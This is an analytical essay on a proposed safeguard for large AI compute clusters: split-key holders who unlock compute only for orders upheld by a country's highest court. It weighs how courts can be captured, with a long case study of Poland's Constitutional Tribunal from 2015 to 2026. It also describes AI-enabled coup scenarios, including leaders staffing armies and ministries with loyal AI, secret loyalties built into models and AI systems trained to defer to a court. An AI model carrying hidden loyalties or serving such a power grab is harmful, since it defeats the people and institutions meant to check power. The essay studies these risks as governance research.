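# Captured constitutional courts and the rule that AI compute keyholders obey only court-upheld orders

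## Compute keyholders and the rule to obey only court-upheld orders

A court-approval rule is a possible safeguard on the use of very large AI computing clusters. Several people or bodies would each hold part of the key to a cluster, and they would obey a government's order to unlock it only after a court had upheld the order. The rule combines the older ideas of splitting control of something dangerous among several people, as militaries do with some nuclear weapons, and making governments answer to judges. Its obvious weakness is that a government that wants to escape legal limits may take over the court first, and would then control the approval the keyholders rely on.

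### Compute and political power

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite a 1.5-billion-fold rise over fourteen years in the compute used to train top models.

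People who want to govern AI look to compute because it is physical, and a building full of chips can't be copied the way an algorithm can. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that outsiders can detect large clusters, suppliers can deny access to them, regulators can count them, and very few companies make the parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. The paper also reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company.

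The same concentration makes compute useful to anyone who wants to seize a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest account of that danger. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and these people can refuse. AI systems that outperform human experts at such work would remove the need for their cooperation. A leader could staff the army and the ministries with systems loyal to one person, developers could build secret loyalties into systems, or a handful of people could keep exclusive access to the strongest systems for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

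Compute matters because it determines how many copies of an AI system can run at once and how much work each can do. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as a human brain. Even if access to the model were shared, the few people with enough compute to run it at full strength would still get far more out of it than everyone else.

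In the Forethought scenario most relevant to a rule about courts, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new government agency. He gains personal access to a vast AI workforce with superhuman skill in persuasion and legal analysis. He then wins elections by landslides, litigates selectively against opponents, invokes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. The dangerous orders come from the lawful government, probably with a legal argument attached, so keyholders who have learned only to keep out intruders would obey them.

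### How several keyholders share one lock

In a threshold scheme, at least *k* of *n* keyholders must consent before anything unlocks. In a 3-of-5 scheme for a large cluster, for example, the keyholders might be the company that runs the data centre, a regulator, an independent auditor, a university and a body in an allied country. The chips carry a public key and start a large job only if it has a digital signature that matches that key. Producing the signature requires a private key that nobody holds in full.

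In a simplified version of the mathematics, the private key is the point where a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, while two leave every possible key equally likely. (Real schemes do this with whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.) When a request arrives, each keyholder who agrees uses their own point to compute a partial signature. Any three partial signatures combine into a valid one, so nobody has to assemble the private key. This part is mature technology. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, describes such signing as the most widely deployed use of multiparty computation in blockchain systems.

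Three of the five keyholders must consent to release the cluster, so three refusals block it. In general, if release requires consent from *k* of *n* keyholders, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. Raising *k* therefore makes misuse harder but deadlock easier.

The protection depends on the keyholders making up their own minds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five would wrongly approve one bad order in ten, independently of the others. The chance that three or more would approve the same bad order is about 0.9 percent. If all five instead follow a court that wrongly approves one bad order in ten, the chance rises to 10 percent, because they all err together. Deferring to the court may still be worthwhile if judges know the law much better than keyholders do, but the protection then depends entirely on the court.

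### Who gives permission in the existing proposals

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the simplest version of shared control over AI hardware, a computer that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. It also gives a hypothetical example in which two rival institutes grant each other some control over their use of a new technology. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the general problem of ensuring that a model is trained or run only when all parties agree.

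Sastry and colleagues are more specific about who the parties might be. They describe a shared "start switch" for the largest computing jobs, with digital votes and vetoes, and suggest giving the control rights to government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a device that stops a nuclear weapon from working until several authorised people have unlocked it. They acknowledge that every veto holder would gain great power over technical progress, and that nobody can vote sensibly on a job without knowing details its owner may want to keep secret. Elsewhere, the paper lists "opportunities for judicial review" among general safeguards on compute regulation, along with inspectors general and public reports. Such review would let a company challenge a regulator in court, but it would not require keyholders to wait for a judgment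 before approving a job.

The most detailed engineering proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to block any operation that breaks an agreed rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a limit on the size of a training run, where the added processor would stop the step that took the run over the limit. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a basic design in which a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a majority of approvers can extend it if talks on the next one fail. They also consider *k*-of-*n* voting, but expect major states to insist on a veto.

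Operating licences are signed permissions that a chip needs to keep working. Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. This protects users well, because a chip would stop working only if every one of those states withheld its licence. But it gives no protection against a would-be autocrat, since a government on the list could license itself. They also discuss licences that only the local government can issue, and concede that such a government could abuse the power. Their proposal is mainly about relations between states, though one footnote addresses domestic power, saying that if a country's military consists largely of AI, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. The signing arrangements give courts no role.

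A wider survey also supports this. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that four require an authority's approval before training. They do not list court approval among the measures, but this is weak evidence because they set out to assess technical feasibility and left legal questions aside.

Forethought comes closest to this rule. It recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI for a coup, and that orders either pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones "with possible judicial vetoes". In an appendix, it repeats that a court might veto unlawful orders, and proposes that projects using a great deal of compute need sign-off from more people. It also lists courts among the overseers of any centralised national AI project, along with legislative committees and, ideally, allied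 nations.

If a court can only veto an order, the order goes ahead whenever the court is too slow or frightened to act, or is closed. An approval rule would instead hold the order until judges approved it. Forethought does not propose an approval rule, and it has doubts about judges. In one of its scenarios, a court under pressure from the head of state allows him to replace civil servants with loyal AI. In an appendix, Forethought also warns against training powerful AI systems to defer fully to any committee that interprets the law, including a court, because the committee could then stage a coup itself. It notes that courts don't have that kind of power today because people would stop deferring to them if their judgments became unreasonable enough.

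None of these proposals makes a court's approval the condition for releasing compute. No scheme of shared cryptographic control over AI training is in operation, and no prototype exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty hardware mechanisms and gives shared cryptographic control the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". The open problems Ansari lists include how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not respond.

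### The plain rule

Nobody has written the rule down, so its terms need to be defined before anyone can test it. The simplest version, the plain rule, is that keyholders release compute for a state order if and only if the country's highest competent court has upheld that order.

An order is a state body's demand that the keyholders unlock a particular cluster for a stated use, amount of compute and period. Each order needs its own court ruling, because otherwise one vague judgment, such as that the government may use national computing resources for security, would authorize every later order. The rule does not cover demands to shut a cluster down or ordinary commercial work.

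The court is whichever one has the final say, under the law in force on the day it rules, on whether such an order is legal. Often that will be a constitutional court, meaning one that can strike down laws and official acts for breaching the constitution. Poland and Hungary have a separate court for this, while the United States leaves it to its ordinary courts, with the Supreme Court at the top. A keyholder following the plain rule therefore goes by current law and does not ask how the judges got their seats or who moved the case to them.

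"Upheld" means that the court has examined the order and found it lawful in a final judgment. An order does not count as upheld when the court refuses to hear the case, dismisses it because the challenger had no right to sue, or rules only provisionally, or when a deadline passes without a ruling. Many legal systems presume an official act valid until a court annuls it, but that presumption is not enough for the keyholders to obey an order.

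While a case is pending, the keyholders keep their keys but grant no new permissions, even in an emergency. Permissions they granted earlier remain valid until they expire. This is a worse form of Ansari's problem of the signatory who does not respond, because a court that does not rule stops all five keyholders from granting permissions, whereas one unresponsive keyholder out of five is only an inconvenience.

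Keyholders must unlock compute if, and only if, a court has upheld the order, and this rule can fail in two ways. The "if" causes a false release when a court upholds an illegitimate order, because keyholders must then unlock compute for it. The "only if" causes a false refusal when a court strikes down a legitimate order, does not rule on it or cannot sit, because keyholders must then withhold compute.

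Both definitions need a standard of legitimacy that does not depend on the ruling itself. If the highest court's approval were enough to make an order legitimate, a false release would be impossible by definition and the rule would look perfect. A workable standard is that an order is illegitimate if it would help its issuer take or keep power outside the constitution's elections and limits. People will disagree about borderline cases, but the cases that worry Forethought, such as using AI to dissolve a legislature, are not borderline.

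A captured court is one that a political camp has remade, by changing its membership, procedure or powers, so that it reliably serves that camp. The camp may add seats or change how judges are chosen (court packing), or remove awkward subjects from the court's jurisdiction (jurisdiction stripping). Every court has judges with political leanings, and a court that sometimes rules against the government that appointed it is not captured. The pressured court in Forethought's scenario might not be captured either, although a keyholder reading its judgment could hardly distinguish it from a captured court.

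### The right answer and the power to hold to it

A scheme may do well on whether the plain rule gives the right answer but badly on whether a keyholder can physically stick to that answer, or the reverse.

If only a contract requires a keyholder's consent, the operator of the data centre can run the machines without it, and so can the police once they are in the building. A cryptographic requirement is harder to get around, but a government can still coerce the keyholders. In the 3-of-5 example, a government with three keyholders inside its borders can arrest them and demand their signatures. Placing three of the five abroad would prevent that, but it would also let foreigners block an elected government.

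The hardware also has limits. Ansari finds that the security features on today's chips fall well short of what would resist a state with physical access to them, though the gap is narrowing, and argues that designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states able to make their own chips could gradually return to producing ones without the lock. The lock also protects only the chips that have it, and Koopmanschap and Barten read the Epoch figures as showing that between hundreds of thousands and millions of frontier chips have no known owner.

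Better locks would not prevent a false release, because the keyholders turn their keys willingly, as the rule requires. Such locks would make a false refusal worse, because they would also keep out a legitimate government. A captured court gives the wrong answer to keyholders who follow the rule. Those who refuse are then defying a court order, and the police may lawfully arrest them.

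## What a court's approval tells a keyholder in theory

Suppose a university holds one of the five keys to a cluster and receives an order to unlock it for an intelligence programme. Its staff probably can't see the secret evidence behind the order, and they have no special skill in constitutional law. Under the plain rule they need neither, because they only have to check whether the highest court has upheld the order. Anyone else can check this too, so the public can tell afterwards whether a keyholder broke the rule. The government also knows before it issues an order whom it will have to convince.

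### The case for waiting for a court

The rule also stops keyholders from becoming unelected rulers. If they decided for themselves which orders to obey, any three of the five could block a programme that a parliament had voted for.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. It argues that these agents should refuse illegal instructions, especially when they work for a government. Developers could instead train agents to follow their own ethical views, but developers are a narrow group of people, whereas elected legislatures make the law and independent judges review it. People also agree more about which texts count as law than about ethics, and the law has a procedure for settling disputes over its meaning. These points also favour relying on a court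 rather than on the private consciences of five keyholders.

The paper is more tentative about contested orders. An agent that trusted its own reading of the law might act on a wildly unorthodox conclusion, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. But many of the legal rules that bind a president are unlikely ever to come before a court. Keyholders can wait for the actual ruling instead of predicting it, but under the plain rule they can never obey an order that no court can review.

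O'Keefe and colleagues also say that an agent predicting how a court would rule shouldn't conclude that an act is lawful because somebody could bribe or frighten the judges into allowing it. They compare this with American federal judges, who sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law, and who clearly shouldn't base the prediction on how easily a swing judge could be bribed. An agent that worked this way would in effect follow an honest court, whereas a keyholder under the plain rule follows the existing court even if its judges have been bribed. The argument for law-following AI therefore supports the plain rule only while the existing court is honest.

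The best argument for the rule concerns what keyholders expect of each other. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If he abuses either group and both resist, he fails. If only one resists, he succeeds, and that group ends up worse off than if it had given in. Each group therefore resists only if it expects the other to join in, and the ruler can discourage that by sharing the gains from abusing one group with the other. Limits on his power last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that he respects them because he expects both groups to resist if he doesn't. A constitution can help by setting limits that both groups recognise. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, applied coordination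 to legal order in general.

Keyholders are in much the same position. In the 3-of-5 scheme, a keyholder who refuses alone may go to prison without stopping anything. If three or more refuse, the order fails, and the officials behind it may be unable to arrest anyone. Everyone refusing and everyone complying are therefore both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each keyholder expects the others to do. A public ruling settles those expectations because all five keyholders see it, each knows that the others have seen it, and the rule requires all of them to act on it. When the court strikes an order down, even a frightened keyholder can refuse with some confidence that others will too.

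### Why a government might leave the court independent

All of this depends on a court that sometimes rules against the government, and a government with enough votes can often get rid of such a court. *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (Ginsburg, 2003) offers a reason politicians create and tolerate these courts. Those who write a constitution don't know who will win later elections. A strong court will get in their way while they govern, but it will also protect them from their successors, so judicial review works as insurance for people who may lose. The book applies this theory to Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. The theory also predicts that a dominant party will create a weaker court because it has less need of insurance. Ginsburg's *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* tests the theory on Eastern Europe by comparing each court's design features with the strength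 of the largest party in the legislature.

A rough calculation shows how the bargain can break down. Let *p* be the governing party's chance of losing the next election, *L* the harm a hostile successor could do to it without a court in the way, and *C* the harm to the party of having its own plans blocked while it governs. The party gains from an independent court as long as *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *L* is four times *C*, the court is worth keeping only while the chance of defeat is above one in five.

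Powerful AI could weaken this bargain in two ways. In Forethought's scenario, the head of state uses his AI workforce to win by landslides, which brings *p* close to zero. *C* also rises, because the court is blocking access to something far more valuable than an ordinary policy. The insurance theory therefore predicts that courts will be least secure in the situation the keyholders are there to prevent.

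Politicians' fear of losing power doesn't always protect courts either. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon 2020) cites Maria Popova's research on post-communist Eastern Europe, where stronger political competition went with less judicial independence. Leaders with dangerous rivals had more need of obedient judges. Popova and Ginsburg may both be right, because Ginsburg's theory fits politicians who are designing a court without knowing who will control the government, while Popova's finding concerns leaders already in office who can use the court to avoid defeat. A keyholder who receives a doubtful order is more likely to be dealing with a leader already in office.

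### Governments that attack the constitution by legal means

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes elected leaders who use their mandates to dismantle constitutional limits through the law. Fabio de Sa e Silva credits Scheppele with developing the idea but says the political scientist Javier Corrales had already used the term. A leader of this kind may pass a statute, amend the constitution with the required majority or lower the retirement age for judges. Elections still take place, and outside observers see nothing illegal. Constitutional democracies arrange their institutions differently, so each change may resemble a rule that works well in another country, even though the changes do damage in combination.

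It is hard to tell from outside whether a government is taking over a court or strengthening it. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan packed the Constitutional Court with judges of his own choosing while giving it many more cases to hear. Because a court with more cases needs more judges, critics couldn't tell which he was doing.

Scheppele's first warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions that check a leader. She estimates that the pretence of constitutional government disappears a little over a decade later. Keyholders following the plain rule would keep obeying the court throughout that time, because a government that is good at producing valid law can meet everything the rule requires.

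A captured court can serve its patrons through what Landau and Dixon call abusive judicial review, meaning decisions that judges intend to undermine the core of electoral democracy and that do significant damage to it. By the core they mean free and fair elections with a minimum set of independent checks on the government. A ruling that merely favours one party doesn't meet the definition.

In the weak form, the court permits an attack on democracy by upholding what politicians have done. Ecuador's constitution required a more demanding procedure for amendments that affected its basic structure. In 2015 the constitutional court nevertheless allowed President Rafael Correa to use the easiest procedure, a vote of the legislature alone, to remove presidential term limits. In the strong form, the court carries out the attack itself. Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party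 in 2017 after a five-hour hearing and two hours of deliberation. More than a hundred of the party's leaders were banned from politics for five years. The party also lost its 55 seats in the 125-seat parliament, and the governing party won every seat at the next election.

Both forms can defeat the plain rule. A court of the weak kind causes a false release by upholding the government's order. A court of the strong kind could act without waiting for an order, by striking down the statute that gave the keyholders their powers or dissolving the party bringing the challenge. It could even order the release itself, and no higher court could review the decision.

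Governments capture courts because people defer to judges. Opposition politicians and foreign governments often accept decisions from a court that they would resist from a president. Landau and Dixon add that a court's reputation for independence may take time to fade. Its approval is therefore most misleading soon after a government has captured it, when keyholders still trust it because of its former judges.

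The court-approval rule would make the court a more attractive target, since whoever controlled the judges would also control the compute. O'Keefe and colleagues foresee a similar pressure on the judiciary if a single judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law. They suggest that panels of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. That would make it harder to steer a case to a friendly judge, but it wouldn't help if keyholders must wait for the highest court and that court has been captured.

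A keyholder might not spot the capture in time. Landau and Dixon list signs such as irregular removals of judges, new rules for selecting them and odd procedure in a particular case. In Nicaragua in 2009, the president of the Supreme Court formally notified the other judges of a vote on term limits only after working hours. Opposition judges didn't appear, pro-government substitutes took their places, and the court removed the limits. But Landau and Dixon expect most signs to be subtler than this, because an obviously obedient court does little to make its patrons look legitimate. In Burundi, the constitutional court let the president run for another term in 2015, and reports that judges had faced death threats emerged only afterwards, so a keyholder who read the judgment on the day it came out wouldn't have known about them.

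Capturing a court doesn't always work. Tushnet (2021), reviewing a later book by Landau and Dixon, finds some of their arguments "mistaken or overstated", though also productive. Landau and Dixon's own cases include failures, such as Senegal, where President Abdoulaye Wade obtained a favourable ruling on term limits and then lost the election. Voters could undo the effect of that ruling because an election still lay ahead. A release of compute is harder to reverse, because keyholders can refuse the next request but can't take back a stolen plan or a trained model.

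It is also hard to prove that judges meant to do harm. Scholars disagree about whether the Thai courts that removed three prime ministers between 2005 and 2015 were attacking democracy or clumsily trying to protect it from a populist movement. The judges' intent matters to a foreign government deciding whether to punish them, but it matters much less to a keyholder, who would unlock the same chips whether the approval was mistaken or malicious.

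Weingast's coordination argument also works in reverse once the court is captured. The ruling is still public, but it now leads all five keyholders to expect compliance. A keyholder who suspects the order is illegitimate has to assume the other four will follow the rule, and so has less reason to resist than if no court had ruled.

### How far an approval should reassure a keyholder

The value of a court's approval depends on the court. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent court upholds 95 percent of legitimate orders and 20 percent of illegitimate ones, and that 10 percent of the orders it reviews are illegitimate. Out of 1,000 orders, it upholds 855 of the 900 legitimate ones and 20 of the 100 illegitimate ones. By waiting for the court, the keyholders reduce the risk that an order they receive is illegitimate from 10 percent to 2.3 percent (20 of 875).

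Suppose a captured court upholds 98 percent of its government's orders, whether or not they are legitimate, and half of the orders are illegitimate. Out of 1,000 orders, it upholds 490 legitimate ones and 490 illegitimate ones. Half of the approved orders are illegitimate, the same share as among all the orders, so keyholders learn nothing from the court's approval about whether an order is legitimate.

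In practice, keyholders may not know whether their country's court is captured. If the chance of capture is 30 percent, then of 10,000 orders spread across many such countries, 7,000 would come from countries with independent courts and 3,000 from countries with captured ones. The 7,000 include 700 illegitimate orders, of which the courts uphold 140. The 3,000 include 1,500 illegitimate orders, of which the courts uphold 1,470. Illegitimate orders therefore make up 22 percent of all orders before any ruling, and about 18 percent of those the courts uphold (1,610 of 9,065).

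| Chance that the court is captured | Illegitimate share of all orders | Illegitimate share of upheld orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 12% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Certain | 50% | 50% |

With a 30 percent chance of capture, 10,000 orders produce 1,610 false releases, and captured courts account for 1,470 of them, or about 91 percent. Even with a 5 percent chance, captured courts account for more than half. Making independent courts more accurate would therefore do little for the keyholders' safety. If those courts never upheld an illegitimate order, the 1,470 false releases in the 30 percent case would remain.

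An approval lowers the risk so little in large part because of the assumption that captured courts and illegitimate orders tend to occur together. If the two were unrelated, with the chance of capture still at 30 percent and the overall share of illegitimate orders still at 22 percent, an approval would lower the risk from 22 percent to about 11 percent, instead of to 18. The assumed link is realistic because a leader who plans to issue illegitimate orders has a strong reason to take over the court first. A keyholder who judges the court by its past record is relying on rulings it made when there was less reason to capture it.

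The 98 percent approval rate matters less than whether the court distinguishes legitimate orders from illegitimate ones. A captured court that upheld only 80 percent of each would still give the keyholders no information, and the risk after an approval in the 30 percent case would be about 16 percent. A captured court that still blocked the worst orders would be more useful, but how real captured courts vote is a question for the statistical evidence.

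Keyholders might also try to judge from a court's rulings whether it is captured. A single approval would raise their estimate of the chance of capture only from 30 to 32 percent. Ten approvals in a row would raise it to 57 percent if the orders were independent. But a government could avoid suspicion by losing some harmless cases, and Landau and Dixon suggest that occasional defeats may make a court's support more valuable to a regime.

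### When the court outlives its patrons

A captured court can also cause false refusals once its patrons lose power. Constitutional judges often serve terms of eight to ten years, longer than most politicians, so a new government may have to work with judges its opponents chose. Scheppele notes that Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary lengthened the terms of the loyalists it put into public institutions so that their influence would outlast a normal government. In Ginsburg's terms, the court then serves as insurance for the old party alone.

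Suppose the new government needs a cluster to defend the country against a cyberattack, and the court strikes down its order. The keyholders must then refuse. As an invented example, suppose 90 percent of the new government's orders are legitimate, but the old judges uphold only 20 percent of its orders, whatever their merits. Out of 1,000 orders, they would block 720 legitimate ones, compared with 45 for the independent court in the earlier example.

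The usual protections for judges make a captured court harder to fix. Landau and Dixon recommend entrenching the rules on appointing and removing judges to slow down a would-be autocrat, but they warn that in a country that is already authoritarian, the same protections can shield antidemocratic judges and prevent a return to democracy. A new government might ignore the court, but then it would have no ruling to show the keyholders, and the cluster would stay locked.

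It might instead add judges or remove the loyalists. Landau and Dixon accept that packing a court can help democracy if would-be authoritarians captured it earlier. To a keyholder, though, the repair looks much like the original capture, because a new majority changes the court's membership and then starts winning its cases. Keyholders who follow the plain rule would obey the repaired court just as they obeyed the captured one. Keyholders who had decided never to trust a packed court would avoid some false releases but might also refuse the country's first legitimate government in years.

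## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal from 2015 to 2026

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has fifteen judges, who decide whether the country's laws comply with its constitution. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects each judge for nine years. Since 2015, one government has filled the Tribunal with loyalists and the next has refused to recognise its rulings. In October 2026, judges elected by the new majority took over the building while police kept the Tribunal's president out. This attempt to repair the captured court looks a lot like another capture.

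### Two sets of five judges

In June 2015 a coalition led by Civic Platform, a liberal-centrist party, passed a new statute on the Tribunal. It let the sitting Sejm choose successors for all five judges whose terms would end that year. Three terms ended on 6 November and two in December. The Sejm elected the five successors on 8 October, seventeen days before an election that the coalition looked likely to lose.

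Law and Justice, a national-conservative party, won that election with an outright majority. President Andrzej Duda, whom the party had backed, did not swear in any of the five judges elected in October. On 25 November the new Sejm passed resolutions declaring that their elections had no legal force, and on 2 December it elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night, hours before the Tribunal was due to rule on the June statute.

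On 3 December the Tribunal held that a Sejm may fill only the seats that fall vacant during its own term. The old Sejm's term ran until 11 November, so it could validly fill the three November seats but not the two December ones. The Tribunal added that the president must take the oaths of properly elected judges without delay. Duda still didn't swear in the three judges properly elected in October, and on 9 December he took the oath of the new majority's fifth judge, Julia Przyłębska. Two of the majority's five judges could properly take the December seats, but the other three took seats that the old Sejm had already filled validly. Poles call these three *dublerzy*, or understudies.

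Law and Justice maintains that all five of its appointments were lawful. According to Szczerbiak's *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (2026), the party says that it was correcting a defeated majority's attempt to entrench its influence, and that the Tribunal exceeded its jurisdiction by ruling on the understudies.

The complaint about entrenchment has some force, since the Tribunal found that the old majority had overreached with two of the five seats. But that justifies replacing two judges, and the new majority replaced five. The objection about jurisdiction is more serious, because the Tribunal reviews laws and has no general power to annul individual appointments. For that reason it declined in January 2016 to rule on the Sejm's resolutions about the judges, so Law and Justice could say that no court had ever annulled its appointments. But the Tribunal did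 review a law in its December judgment. If the June statute gave a valid basis for filling the three November seats, those seats were no longer vacant for the new majority to fill.

### The laws of 2015 and 2016

The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, let the two undisputed new judges hear cases from January 2016 but not the disputed ones, which left twelve working judges. A statute of 22 December 2015 had raised the quorum for a full bench from nine to thirteen and required a full bench for most reviews of legislation. The Tribunal could therefore reach the new quorum only by admitting at least one of the disputed judges.

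The same statute required a two-thirds majority for full-bench rulings, instead of a simple majority. On a bench of fifteen, striking down a law would take ten votes. The new parliamentary majority had elected five of the judges, so without their votes, all ten older judges would have had to agree. The Tribunal also had to hear cases in the order they arrived, and a full bench could not hold a hearing until six months after the parties were notified. A challenge to a new law would go to the back of the queue while the law stayed in force. The statute took effect on the day it was published, so the Tribunal was supposed to follow the new rules even when deciding whether they were constitutional.

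On 9 March 2016 the twelve judges ignored those rules and struck the statute down, with two dissents. They relied on a constitutional clause that makes them subject only to the constitution. Under the constitution, the Tribunal's judgments are final, the government must publish them immediately, and they take effect on publication. The prime minister, Beata Szydło, refused to publish this one. Her government argued that twelve judges sitting in breach of the statute had produced only an opinion, so there was no judgment to publish.

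Both positions are somewhat circular. The government assumed the statute was valid, and the Tribunal had to assume it could sit before it could hold the statute invalid. The Tribunal's position is still better, because otherwise any parliament could protect a law from review by setting a quorum the court can't reach.

Szydło's government later withheld other judgments. Parliament passed another statute on the Tribunal in July 2016, and the Tribunal struck down parts of it in August. The government then published 21 delayed rulings together in the official journal but left out the March and August judgments on the Tribunal itself. It published those two in June 2018, when the laws they concerned were no longer in force, with a note saying that the Tribunal had issued them unlawfully.

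### How Przyłębska became president

Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. Duda appointed Przyłębska acting president, a post created by new legislation, and she admitted the three understudies to the bench. According to *Spór o kworum w TK ma swoją historię* (2026), an article in the major Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, she called the judges' General Assembly the day after taking the post to propose candidates for the permanent presidency. Eight judges refused to vote, partly because of how she had called the meeting. Another judge, Stanisław Rymar, was on leave and offered to take part if she moved the meeting to the next day, but she refused.

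Six judges voted, including all three understudies. Przyłębska received five votes and Mariusz Muszyński, one of the understudies, received one. The Tribunal's vice-president, Stanisław Biernat, objected that a valid resolution needed at least eight voters, half of the fifteen seats rounded up. Muszyński replied that the judges had followed the law in force. The television station TVN24 reported that the assembly never voted on the resolution it was supposed to send to Duda. Duda appointed Przyłębska on 21 December.

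The Tribunal's presidency was valuable because the president assigns judges to cases. Most of the judges at that point had taken office before Law and Justice came to power, but a president who picks the panels doesn't need a majority of the whole court. As terms expired, the Sejm under Law and Justice elected new judges, and by early 2018 it had elected most of the fifteen.

### What the Tribunal did for the government

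In March 2017 the Tribunal upheld a bill that let regional governors give priority to rallies that recur at the same place and barred other gatherings within 100 metres of them. The best-known recurring rally at the time was the monthly commemoration of the 2010 air crash that killed President Lech Kaczyński. His brother Jarosław, the leader of Law and Justice, spoke there, and counter-protesters had begun to turn up. President Duda had sent the bill to the Tribunal before signing it, so he could present the law as checked by the country's highest constitutional judges.

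Other rulings helped the government take control of the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates judges to Poland's ordinary courts. In June 2017, at the request of the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, the Tribunal held that the existing way of choosing the council's members was unconstitutional. Parliament then passed a law under which the Sejm, instead of other judges, chose the council's fifteen judicial members. The reconstituted council, which benefited from that law and wanted it upheld, asked the Tribunal to review it, and the Tribunal upheld it in March 2019.

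In October 2020, the Tribunal struck down the provision allowing abortion in cases of severe foetal abnormality, the ground for nearly all legal abortions in Poland. The application came from a group made up mostly of Law and Justice members of parliament. Because the judges made the change, the party avoided a parliamentary vote that would have divided it. After the largest street protests in decades, the government waited until late January 2021 to publish the ruling. By controlling publication, it kept the power to decide when even a friendly court's judgments took effect.

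These rulings aren't equally good evidence of abuse. The abortion ruling helped the governing party, but it didn't affect elections or the checks on the government, so it falls outside Landau and Dixon's definition of abusive judicial review. The rulings on the judicial council come much closer to meeting it, because they removed an independent check. Three examples are also too few to show how often the judges sided with the government, and a court may side with a government because it agrees on the merits.

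### A government that stopped listening

Law and Justice lost its majority in the election of October 2023, and Donald Tusk formed a centrist coalition. In March 2024 the new Sejm passed a resolution stating that public bodies might break the law by acting on the Tribunal's rulings. The government then stopped publishing the rulings. Parliament also passed bills to rebuild the Tribunal, but President Duda referred them to the Tribunal itself for review.

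Tusk's government argued that the whole Tribunal was contaminated. According to Szczerbiak, it reasoned that the understudies and their successors held their seats unlawfully, and that both Przyłębska and Bogdan Święczkowski, who succeeded her in 2024, had become president through flawed procedures. The government also relied on rulings by European courts. It saw non-recognition as the only way to stop its opponents from using the Tribunal to block its programme.

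This argument works best for cases that a disputed judge helped to decide. For the others, the government has to rely on the improper appointment of the Tribunal's presidents, who chose every panel. Law and Justice replies that no government may choose which judgments to obey. Tusk's ministers could point out that the party did just that in 2016, but then they would have to explain why it is acceptable now. They say that the earlier Tribunal was lawful and the later one isn't. That distinction is plausible, but the official journal is missing judgments from both periods.

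In September 2024 the Tribunal held that the Sejm had acted unconstitutionally when it set up a committee to investigate the previous government's use of Pegasus, a spyware program for hacking phones. The committee continued its work despite the ruling. A rule of strict obedience to the Tribunal would have let judges elected by the previous parliamentary majority end an inquiry into surveillance by that majority's government.

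Ten years after Szydło first withheld a judgment from publication, ordinary courts still had to work out for themselves what legal effect an unpublished judgment had. Rzeczpospolita's *Ogłoszenie czy publikacja przez rząd?* (2026) reports that a regional court in Kraków asked the Supreme Court whether Tribunal rulings that reject one reading of a provision without striking it down allow someone to reopen a finished case. Part of the problem is whether a judgment binds once the Tribunal announces it, as the Tribunal holds, or only once the government publishes it.

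### The takeover of October 2026

The coalition also left the Tribunal's vacancies unfilled until it changed course in March 2026. By September the Sejm had elected eight new judges. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda as president in August 2025 and is also aligned with Law and Justice, swore in three of them (Sławomir Patyra, Magdalena Bentkowska and Dariusz Szostek). He refused to swear in the other five (Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, Krystian Markiewicz, Marcin Dziurda, Maciej Taborowski and Maciej Berek, who had been a minister under Tusk). Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026) gives his reasons as concerns about their qualifications or the way the Sejm had chosen them.

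The five took their oaths in parliament instead, using the words "before the President" although he wasn't there. Święczkowski allowed the three judges sworn in by Nawrocki to hear cases, and kept the five out.

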